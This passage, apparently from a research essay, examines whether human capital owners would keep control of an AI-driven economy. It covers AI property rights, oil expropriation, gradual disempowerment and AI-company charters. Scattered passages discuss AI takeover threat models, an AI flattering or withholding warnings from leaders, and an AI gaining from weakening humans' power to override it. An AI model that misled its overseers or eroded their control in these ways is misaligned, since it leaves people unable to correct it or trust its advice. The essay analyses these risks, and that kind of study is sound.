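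Millidge adds that even a 1% leak of value to newcomers would eventually dilute the original owners' share to almost nothing. This is true, but whether it matters within a lifetime depends on the size of the leak. Suppose the economy keeps doubling, and each time newcomers take 1% of the gains on the old owners' capital and keep all the gains on their own. After ten doublings, the old owners still hold 95% of everything. If newcomers take 50% instead, the old owners' share falls below 6%, because they are about 58 times richer but the economy has grown 1,024-fold. Millidge thinks incumbents have probably captured less than half of new value, both in the Industrial Revolution and today, so the second case is closer to his view.

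The decline of the aristocracy is a weaker precedent for individual investors than for humanity as a whole. In the LessWrong discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a commenter notes that aristocrats made personal choices and that some became industrialists and profited greatly. A landowner who bought railway shares could stay rich while his class declined. Unlike current AI systems, the industrialists who replaced the aristocrats could own property. Unless AI systems become able to own property, in law or in practice, any wealth that today's investors lose will go to other people, such as the founders of new companies.

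### The case that it would last

Rudolf Laine argues in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that money will buy more once AI replaces labour. Today, rich investors struggle to buy talent because exceptional people are scarce, hard to identify and often attached to a particular mission. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin, but SpaceX decisively overtook it despite starting two years later and having less money for most of its history. An AI as good as the best human researcher could be copied for anyone who could pay for the chips.

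People who lack capital would find it much harder to catch up. Laine expects AI to weaken most of the ways outsiders gain wealth or influence, with politics among the least affected. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a stronger version of this argument, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice, so everyone's capital grows at the same rate and the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed.

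Laine also doubts that governments would choose to level wealth. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions in inequality have always come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. This offers owners some reassurance if the transition is peaceful, but less if several governments believe that AI will decide who dominates the world, because that belief could lead to war.

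Laine's argument explains why a share would be worth more, but gives less reason to think anyone would honour it. He points out that states have treated their citizens well partly because they needed skilled workers and loyal soldiers. After automation, a state competing with its rivals would gain more by spending on AI than on people. He thinks democracy is the best protection, but notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Existing owners would be hard to displace through the market, but they would depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needed them.

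The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 Overcoming Bias post, *Prefer Law To Values*, that people should judge very capable robots the way they would judge a foreign country to retire in. They would want low prices and little crime, but wouldn't much care whether the locals shared their values. Hanson thinks that if the robots used the same law with humans as among themselves, humanity's "retirement income" could support a comfortable life. In another Overcoming Bias post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings today, with secure property rights later, could ensure that many descendants survive.

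One weakness in the comparison is that young people expect to grow old, so they have a personal interest in protecting pensioners, whereas AI systems will never become human. But AI systems might become obsolete, and one that expected to be replaced could have a similar interest in protecting owners who no longer work.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* develops Hanson's idea into an argument about coordination. The other 49 American states could confiscate Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property, by changing the constitution or by winning a war, which they would do easily. Assadi thinks they don't partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. He argues that AI systems that owned property, traded and signed contracts would have the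 same reason to leave human owners alone, even when people had nothing left to sell. He therefore proposes giving AIs property rights and wages. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says wages would also give companies a commercial reason to align their models, since only an AI that wanted to repay its makers would do so.

Assadi's proposal depends on there being many AIs that can't fully trust one another. A single dominant AI would have no one to reassure, and AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need property rights to avoid conflict. Assadi considers both scenarios unlikely. He gives a 5–10% chance to an explosive feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, while Tom Davidson gives a 40% chance to a related surge in AI research.

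### Whether AI could exclude only humans

If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of an online supplement to a book about superintelligence, argues that even if AIs needed property law, that law would not have to cover people. Nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking his own hens' eggs, and AIs could likewise rob humans while remaining trustworthy to one another. They might also check each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, which people could not do. The page compares human ownership of an AI economy to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. We can predict that the humans in that city would take the property from the mice without knowing how or when.

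In reply to similar worries, Assadi argues that people can communicate with AIs in a way that hens and mice can't communicate with people, and that neural networks are too opaque for one AI simply to read another's intentions. He also points out that organisations of very different ability share one legal system today. Amazon, for example, doesn't seize the goods of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is vastly more sophisticated than he is.

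Assadi's own historical cases show the limits of that comparison. President Jackson's government broke treaties with the Cherokees and other tribes and took their land. He stresses that other tribes then became less willing to negotiate and that the wars that followed were expensive. But white Americans went on buying, selling and inheriting land, so a society can exclude one group from its property law without destroying that law for everyone else. In Tasmania, settlers took everything from a people who had no authorities to negotiate with. The British in India, by contrast, let some royal houses keep their lands until 1948.

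Assadi infers from these cases that AIs would be more likely to take human property if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appeared suddenly. If AIs developed gradually inside organisations that also included people, nobody could easily take property from all humans without harming the AIs that worked and traded with them. This seems the best reading of the cases. But none of them involved owners who had become economically useless, so they are better evidence about the period when humans and AIs still work together than about what comes afterwards.

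### The obsolescing bargain

States have often honoured foreign investors' property while they needed the investors and taken it when they no longer did. An oil company deciding where to drill is in a strong position because governments want its money and skills and it can go elsewhere, but once it has spent billions on wells, it can't move them. The economist Raymond Vernon described this in 1971 as the obsolescing bargain. A state's leverage grows after the investor has sunk its money, so the original terms no longer match the two sides' bargaining power. FREE Policy Briefs' *Institutional Resource Curse* describes the problem as particularly severe in oil and gas because the sunk investments are so large.

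VoxEU's *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, a summary of research by the economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin, explains why oil companies can't rely on contracts to prevent seizures. A contract could in theory do so by raising taxes automatically when the oil price rises, but the government that signs it also enforces it. A company's only protections are the government's wish for efficient production in future and political checks that make the government pursue the country's long-term interest.

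An invented example illustrates their argument. An oil field earns $10 billion a year, half of which goes to the state in tax. If the state seized the field, it would keep all of this year's earnings, $5 billion more than the tax. But it would run the field less well and earn only $4 billion in each later year, $1 billion less than the tax. At a discount rate of 10%, that permanent loss is equivalent to losing $10 billion today, twice the gain from seizing the field.

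In a normal year, the state would gain $5 billion by seizing the company but lose $10 billion in future revenue, so it doesn't seize it. If a price spike raises one year's earnings to $40 billion, the gain rises to $20 billion and exceeds the loss. A more patient government, with a discount rate of 4%, would value the future loss at $25 billion and still not seize the company.

The three economists tested this reasoning on all 73 expropriations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002. Seizures were more likely when the oil price was high relative to its long-run trend and political institutions were weak, as measured by constraints on the executive and the level of democracy. The results held when they allowed for fixed differences between countries, so the same country was more likely to expropriate when its institutions were weaker. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants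 of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, extended the data to 2006 and reached the same conclusions. Mahdavi (2014) looked at when states founded national oil companies and also found that they did so more often when prices were high and leaders faced few constraints.

Comparing countries can help show whether institutions affect seizures, but it helps less with oil prices, because all producers face roughly the same world price. Most of the seizures happened in the 1970s, when prices were high, but governments may also have been copying one another. Seizures returned when prices rose again in the 2000s, which makes it less likely that the link with prices is a coincidence.

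Many governments took control but left the companies some of the income. In 2007 Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron stayed in Venezuela but gave up their controlling interests to the state oil company, while ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had to abandon their investments. Shell sold 50% plus one share of a Russian project after an environmental agency threatened its licence. Bolivia's vice president said that foreign firms could still earn profits there, "but never again can they be the owners". An AI investor could likewise keep rights to income but have no say over how the AI is trained or used.

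### How far oil resembles AI

Like an oil price spike, an AI breakthrough could suddenly make a company's assets much more valuable. But owners would be in the most danger if the state could run those assets well without the company. Oil states hesitated to seize fields because they ran them less well than the companies did. In the example, a state that could make more than $5 billion a year in profit by running the fields itself would gain from seizing them whatever the oil price. AI companies would face the same risk once a seized model could do their researchers' work.

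Chips lose value quickly, which favours the owners of data centres. An oil field can produce for decades, but chips that lose 30% of their value each year are worth about half as much after two years. A government that seized a data centre would soon need new chips, which few countries can make. The owners' bargain with the government would therefore become obsolete more slowly in a country that only hosts data centres than in one that also controls the supply of chips.

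The oil studies cover foreign companies, whose owners usually can't vote in the country that takes their property. American investors in American AI companies can vote, lobby and sue, and the Takings Clause entitles them to compensation, so the evidence applies most directly to data centres that American companies build abroad. Within the United States, the finding about institutions is more relevant than the one about prices. It suggests that owners would become less secure if courts and legislators could no longer restrain a president.

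### Who would take control

Ownership could fail because a state confiscates shares, because managers ignore the shareholders, or because AI systems stop respecting human claims.

| What goes wrong | What still works | Who gains control | What owners might keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state confiscates | Courts and police, which enforce the new rules | Officials | Compensation, or profits without votes |
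| Managers ignore owners | The register, and perhaps the payment of dividends | Executives or founders | Whatever income the managers choose to pay |
| AI stops respecting human claims | Possibly property law among AIs | AI systems | Whatever the AIs allow |

Confiscation has usually damaged the economy. Assadi cites Soviet Russia, which nationalized industry without compensation and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. The economy collapsed and Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years, although civil war also did much of the damage. AI could make confiscation less harmful. Trammell and Patel suggest that a state that owned all the capital could still let AI entrepreneurs compete and experiment, without planning the economy centrally. If they are right, rulers would lose one of their best practical reasons to leave property in private hands.

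Citizens might also lose their means of resisting. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit disputed their hope that people's ability to cause destruction would protect democracy. He argued that weapons such as engineered viruses would threaten people much more than they would threaten a state that ran on machines, and that a state facing this threat would have a motive to reduce the population that posed it.

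Managers could take control from shareholders without any change in the law. Millidge notes that investors who hold shares in many companies have little reason to study any one of them, while managers know the business and work on it full time. He expects this gap to widen when AI runs companies faster than people can follow. The loss of control would be hard to see from outside, because shareholders could go on receiving dividends and electing directors long after their votes had stopped affecting what the company did. Courts could help only if someone noticed and sued, and a state strong enough to discipline the managers of the leading AI companies would also be strong enough to confiscate the companies.

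Millidge wants to prevent populations of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves, because they would gradually acquire the economy, whereas Assadi wants AIs to own property so that they have something to lose in a revolt. Mowshowitz points out that both approaches have a difficulty, since AIs without property rights would struggle to do business, but AIs with them would eventually own nearly all the capital even if they never stole anything. Under Assadi's plan, human investors might therefore keep every share they own and become far richer, while AI owners held most of the shareholder votes.

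## Arguments that no human group would keep control

Owners, voters and rulers could keep all their legal rights and still lose control of advanced AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without a coup or a rebellion by machines, as organisations replace people with AI that works better or costs less.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people even as well as they do. One reason is that people influence them deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, so an institution that treats too many people badly weakens itself. The researchers suspect that this dependence matters more than votes or boycotts, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

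### What happens when institutions stop needing people

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and household spending makes up about 70%. People therefore do most of the economy's work and largely decide what it produces. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that gives them a say as consumers, and they could no longer threaten to strike. If people's spending tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would live far better than today, but their spending would fall from about 70% of GDP to about 2%, and most businesses could ignore them.

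Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can't afford necessities. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper and former team leader at Anthropic, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that the comfortable stage might last a long time, until growth made some basic resource scarce again.

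Ideas and customs have so far needed people to spread. A recipe spreads because it helps the people who use it, and a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. A minor early case is Sydney, a hostile, emotional persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Culture affects control because it shapes what owners, voters and rulers want. A president who came to believe AI should govern might hand over power willingly.

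States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Automation would weaken this dependence, even if nobody planned to seize power. Legislators might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until nobody could follow the law without AI. Duvenaud told Wiblin that politicians could become "passthroughs" for AI. He also expects governments to restrict protest, because a state could not cope if 30% or 40% of its people had time to agitate all day.

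### Why one system might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect citizens from economic change, or on democracy to keep the state in check, can move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, people can buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the state polices AI-made propaganda, officials gain power over what citizens believe. Giving voters more direct control over the state would also increase the influence of any propaganda that had changed what they want.

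Companies can also turn economic power into political and cultural power. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing governments and public opinion, and companies that profit from automation would have a similar motive to oppose limits on it. As AI improved, a country that insisted on human workers would also give up more output. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect measures such as compulsory human oversight to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping the process.

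### A company whose owners lose control

Owners could lose control of a company while keeping every legal right over it. In a hypothetical example, four siblings own all the shares in a delivery company and make up its board. The company makes eight kinds of decision, from daily prices to long-term borrowing. Its rivals have handed all eight to AI, and competition has reduced those rivals' profits to 3% of sales. Each kind of decision that the siblings leave to people costs the company 1% of sales, because people are slower and make worse choices.

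The siblings can keep three kinds of decision in human hands and break even. Then AI improves, and each kind they keep costs the company 4% of sales. If they kept even one, the company would make a loss of 1% of sales each year and eventually go bankrupt, so they hand all eight kinds over to AI.

The siblings can still have control after handing the last decision to the AI. If they want only profit and the AI earns it, they are getting what they would have ordered anyway. They have lost control once they want the company to do something different and no order they can give would make it do so for long. Suppose they want to drop a customer that mistreats drivers and accounts for 4% of sales. The AI obeys, the company loses money, and within a few years a rival has both the customer and the siblings' warehouses. The siblings could instead sell or close the company, but neither would help the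 drivers.

Owners therefore lose control over such choices when the company can no longer afford them, which may happen before the owners try to make one. An AI company's owners could be in the same position if they could cancel a training run but knew a rival would finish a similar model a month later.

Gradual disempowerment depends on close competition. A company with a long lead and profits of 30% of sales could afford to keep seven kinds of decision in human hands, even if each cost 4% of sales. Gradual disempowerment is therefore most plausible when rivals are evenly matched, whereas a long lead would help a company head planning a coup. It also depends on rivals failing to cooperate. If all the delivery companies agreed to drop customers who mistreat drivers, or a law required it, none would lose business to the others.

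### The Intelligence Curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from the same loss of leverage but expect a few people to keep power, at least at first. They describe companies automating from the bottom up. Companies stop hiring junior staff, then dismiss the ones they have, then dismiss managers, until only the top executives remain to direct the AI. In one example, AI does an employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs, so a company that keeps its staff out of loyalty loses to one that doesn't. In the last stage, which they call their most speculative, some boards replace the executives too.

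Laine argues that states treat citizens well partly because they need them, and Drago and Laine extend this point to companies. If AI provides the revenue, both states and companies lose much of their reason to pay for schools or salaries. They compare this to oil states, whose rulers can grow rich without educated or healthy citizens. Such neglect is not inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but by 2010 about 9 children died per thousand births in Oman, compared with 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

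They describe an economy in which AI companies, landlords, energy suppliers and governments trade mostly with one another. They call these powerful actors "likely human-controlled (at least for a while)", which leaves room for Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion. Their own remedies are meant to keep ordinary people's leverage while people still have it: AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, AI that serves individual users directly, and stronger democratic institutions.

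Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, also expects gradual change to favour a small group. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she warned that this change could give a small elite effective control over global political and economic decisions.

### The objection that someone must still give the orders

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose their influence in this way. But he argues that if AI systems obey their operators, someone is still giving the orders. Some humans would therefore keep power, and it would be concentrated among capital owners, executives and officials.

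He applies this to each of the three systems. When human wages end, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and obedient AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax more than half and give the money to people. Those people would remain the main customers for culture, which would limit how far culture could turn against them. In government, Davidson can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power. They would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

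Davidson guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because it might make better choices than people and so increase people's effective control.

Ordinary people lose their influence whether or not this objection is right. The objection also depends on what it means for AI to obey. An AI might carry out every instruction without mentioning where the instructions will lead. In an online reply to Davidson, Jan Kulveit wrote that the danger remains even if AI does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agreed that the danger would disappear if AI did what humanity as a whole would want on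 reflection. Davidson answered that he would worry much less about AI that met the first, lower standard than about AI that seeks power.

### Replies to the objection

The three main replies depend to different degrees on AI being imperfectly aligned. The judgements in this table are inferences from the arguments.

| Reply | Does it need imperfect alignment? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
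| Competition dictates the orders | No | Close rivals can't agree on limits |
| Leaders depend on AI advice | Yes, though flattery or omissions could be enough | Leaders have no independent way to check it |
| Institutions that serve themselves outlast others | No, if AI obeys the institution's rules | Nobody can change those rules in practice |

Duvenaud told Wiblin that any party in power would face the same competitive pressure, so voters could change the government without changing the policy. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes this loss of control from authoritarian rule, because everyone can lose influence at once if a system settles into a state nobody wanted, and perfectly obedient AI would not prevent this.

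But competition alone may not permanently take power from leaders. Davidson suggests that in the worst case they could wait in a bunker while obedient AI competed for them, and later control whatever it had won. That would fail only if the competition never ended, or if it destroyed what the leaders cared about.

**Dependence on advice.** Truthful advice gives a leader more control, so this reply works only if the AI misleads its users in some way, even if it isn't seeking power. Arguing against his own position, Davidson imagines a market in which customers prefer AI that flatters them and developers stop selling models that give unwelcome warnings. Eventually the companies' own leaders have no honest model to consult. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought employees would have strong reasons to want truthful models.

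*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) expresses the loss as a formula:

Disempowerment = value attainable alone − expected value with AI advice

Both values are judged by the person's original goals. If she could have achieved 10 units alone and can now expect 7, her disempowerment is 3. As the AI gains influence over her, she becomes less able to manage without its advice, even though her goals stay the same. An outside cap on that influence would limit this part of the loss. The model leaves out advice that changes what she wants, which may be the greater danger if Kulveit and colleagues are right about culture.

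*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human power to override an AI as a disadvantage to that AI, whatever its goal. Even a system that correctly aimed at human welfare might then benefit from weakening that power, without pressure from competitors. It would share its operators' aims but not reliably obey them, so the objection's assumption would be false.

**Selection among institutions.** Competition may also cause institutions that keep people in charge to shrink or disappear, if those that hand authority to AI perform better. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit doubts that the people at the top of a state or company fully control it even now. Early British kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the revenue. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the present king has almost no such power. Kulveit expects a government's AI to likewise serve the institution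 rather than the person who heads it. If it served a president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, which he thinks both the state and its citizens would resist.

This seems the strongest of the three replies, because a safeguard against coups could contribute to the loss of human control. Forethought wants AI to put the law above any leader's orders. If such AI ran most of the government, it might obey the rules perfectly and yet no official could redirect it. People would keep control if a legislature could rewrite the rules and the AI complied, but that control might be only nominal if legislators needed the AI to tell them what the rules meant.

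Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't foresee losing control and change the AI's goals. Another commenter in the discussion points out that Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. That history supports a forecast of violent takeover better than one of gradual loss of control.

Mild misalignment might also be temporary. Davidson expects companies to have millions of AI systems work on alignment, each thinking at more than a hundred times human speed. These systems should improve later ones if they are reasonably honest. Sabotaging the work would mean that AI was seeking power, so the disempowerment would no longer be gradual.

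### Forecasts, models and early measurements

Forecasts of gradual disempowerment vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He puts four-fifths of that risk between 2030 and 2040. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual loss of control as the baseline even if AI is aligned to its user and developer, and says humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

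Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, but this estimate includes other routes to that outcome. He told Wiblin that in the most likely future, people lose some influence gradually before alignment fails or AI takes over more quickly. He also admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting a small share of the AI economy's income forever.

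*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that the gradual scenarios leave out organised opposition. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that would slow it. He points out that people act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of advanced AI could similarly cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

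This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and how AI could help a state suppress it. But they mostly describe a time when the state no longer needs its citizens. Jedlička's point is more convincing for the years before that, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders.

How long that period lasts depends partly on how quickly institutions lose the ability to work without AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses a loss rate of 8% a year, based partly on studies of how much knowledge organisations lose when they outsource work. At that rate alone, an institution would lose half this ability in about eight years. The paper also tests rates from 3% to 15%, at which losing half would take from about 23 years down to about four. Even this range may be too narrow, because outsourcing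 to other people is an imperfect guide to relying on AI.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use AI models. It does not treat following AI advice as a loss of power in itself. It predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with independent AI. If those teams are more efficient but their work no longer reflects the values of people working without AI, important work could drift away from human values while people still do part of it.

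Evidence from workplaces is thinner. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. Job titles don't show whether supervisors can overrule the AI, in which case they may have gained control, or only sign its decisions, in which case they have probably lost it. EconoTimes describes a wider loss of influence as possible in the future but not yet measured.

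### How to tell whether nobody is in control or a few people are

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how complex laws become. These measures would show how much people had delegated to AI, but all four could rise whether AI served a few people or nobody. Drago and Laine propose tracking where states get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. A large rise in that share would suggest that governments needed their citizens less, but it wouldn't show who directed the companies.

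*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), but acknowledges that a single score does not show how influence is distributed. An average of 0.01 could mean that one person in a hundred has full influence or that everyone has almost none.

Better evidence would come from cases where a leader wants something that competition does not reward. The tests below are inferences from the arguments.

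| What happens | Sign that a few people are in control | Sign that nobody is |
|---|---|---|
| A leader gives a costly order | The AI carries it out and the policy lasts | The leader has to reverse it, or a rival takes over the business |
| A leader dies or resigns unexpectedly | The organisation follows the successor's different aims | It continues as before despite those aims |
| Rival leaders say they want to slow down | They agree on limits and keep to them | They continue at the same speed |
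| Officials change the AI's rules | Its behaviour changes as they intended | Its behaviour stays the same, or they can't tell |

An AI obeying an order that loses money is stronger evidence of human control than it obeying a profitable one, because it might have chosen the profitable course anyway. Leaders' statements are weak evidence of who is in control, since a powerful executive may blame competition for an unpopular choice and a figurehead may pretend to be in charge. Rival leaders' failure to slow down is also weak evidence that they lack control, because they may never have wanted to slow down.

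Unexpected departures of leaders avoid some of these problems because nobody times them to suit a policy. But a company might stay on course simply because its new leader agrees with the old one, so researchers would have to compare many cases. They would also need cases from before AI took over the work, because Kulveit's reply to Davidson suggests that some leaders may already have less control than their titles imply.

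## Company charters and share votes: what investors can decide today

Company charters can be used to directly test the forecast that investors will control advanced AI, because they determine who elects the directors and so who can replace a chief executive. Anthropic's charter is the most informative because the company had to describe it in detail before selling shares to the public. When the sale closed in November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Those investors can't elect any directors unless the founders consent or disagree among themselves.

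### Anthropic's five classes of stock

The terms appear on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and again in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. The general vote in the table covers whatever the company puts to all its shareholders, such as a merger.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
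|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
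| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and it fills four of the board's seven seats. The general vote fills the other three. Reuters reported that these would go to chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and a director still to be named (republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), investors with preferred shares had their own seat before the listing. Investors therefore seem to have lost the only director they could choose when Anthropic went public.

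The seven founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, so any four of them can control that block (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Their special share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A founder can lose membership by resigning, dying or selling too many shares, or for misconduct.

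But the arrangement could outlast all seven founders. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that each founder can name confidential, ranked successors. According to Reuters, a September draft counts successors towards the minimum of three. Even if the founders' share disappeared, Class A holders would gain only the general vote and three board seats, because the trust's power to choose the majority has no end date.

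### How strong the trust is

The trust gained its majority slowly and then lost it for a time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust could at first choose one of five directors. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Anthropic appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. One of them resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty in October. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break most ties. For about five months, he and the other two shareholder directors could have outvoted the trust's directors, although the trust was supposed to have a majority under the charter.

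Trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), trustees choose directors, directors supervise executives, and executives and staff decide how to build and release the model. Before the listing, the trust had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice would give its directors time to object if they were willing to.

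Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders can also overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards, so investors would not control it in either period.

### What a tenth of the public shares would buy

Suppose an investor bought a tenth of the shares in the offering, or 112.7 million, for about $9.4 billion. The founders hold roughly 240 million Class A shares each, so the class contains at least 2.8 billion shares and the investor has at most 4% of it. That gives her about 2% of the general vote (0.04 × 49.9%), and probably less, because early investors and employees are likely to hold Class A shares too. An investor with a tenth of the entire class would have about 5% of the general vote.

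A Class A shareholder in Anthropic can vote on three directors and on any merger, but she loses whenever four founders vote against her, even if every other Class A holder votes with her. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that such holders generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote". She has no vote on the trust's four directors, or on whether the company trains a model, releases it or sells it to an army. The board also decides whether she receives a dividend.

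Her votes would count for more if the founders disagreed. When there is no majority among them, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a majority of Class A decides. The seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, but a tie would become possible if one of them left. Even then, the founders would vote 1.7 billion Class A shares of their own, about fifteen times her holding.

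An Anthropic shareholder has some rights that don't depend on the founders. She can sell her shares, and Delaware law, which governs Anthropic's charter, gives each class of shares a separate vote on amendments that would damage that class's rights. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. If the directors of a listed public benefit corporation fail to do this, anyone with at least $2 million of its stock can sue. But the same duty gives directors a good defence if they withhold a profitable model because they think it is dangerous.

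The founders' voting power depends very little on how much of the company they own. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into a charitable fund and described them as about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, which puts the seven founders' stake at about 10%. They have pledged to give away four-fifths of that stake, leaving 2% of the company, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. If all seven did so, they would hold a majority of the general vote while owning 0.2% of the company. With ten-vote shares, they would need to own more than 9.1% for the same majority.

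Investors bought the shares anyway, and they have often done well from similar arrangements. According to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg cites, since 1980 technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control raises returns, because the most sought-after companies can most easily refuse to sell votes. For the same reason, investors are unlikely to force the leading AI companies to give them more say.

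### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI put its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it but controls the board through a special class of stock called Class N. Anthropic uses the same letter for shares with no votes.

OpenAI's commitments to the California Attorney General (2025) give the foundation "sole power" to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds those shares. They also give it power to remove directors, but do not describe that power as "sole". Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised the restructuring, also describes the foundation's removal power as non-exclusive. Investors may therefore have some way to remove a director, but the foundation would choose the replacement.

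Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general secured a condition barring OpenAI's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

The foundation may not be independent enough to use these powers. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards, and Transformer describes them as largely deferring to chief executive Sam Altman. OpenAI has since made the boards somewhat more separate. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.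 But according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe to release.

OpenAI's outside shareholders may learn more about their rights if the company lists its stock. Wehner reported in June that the company had filed confidentially for a listing but had not settled on a date (*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026).

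### Founder votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no equivalent of the trust or the foundation. Shares with ten votes each gave Larry Page and Sergey Brin just over half the votes at Alphabet in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg about 60% at Meta. Elon Musk has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX.

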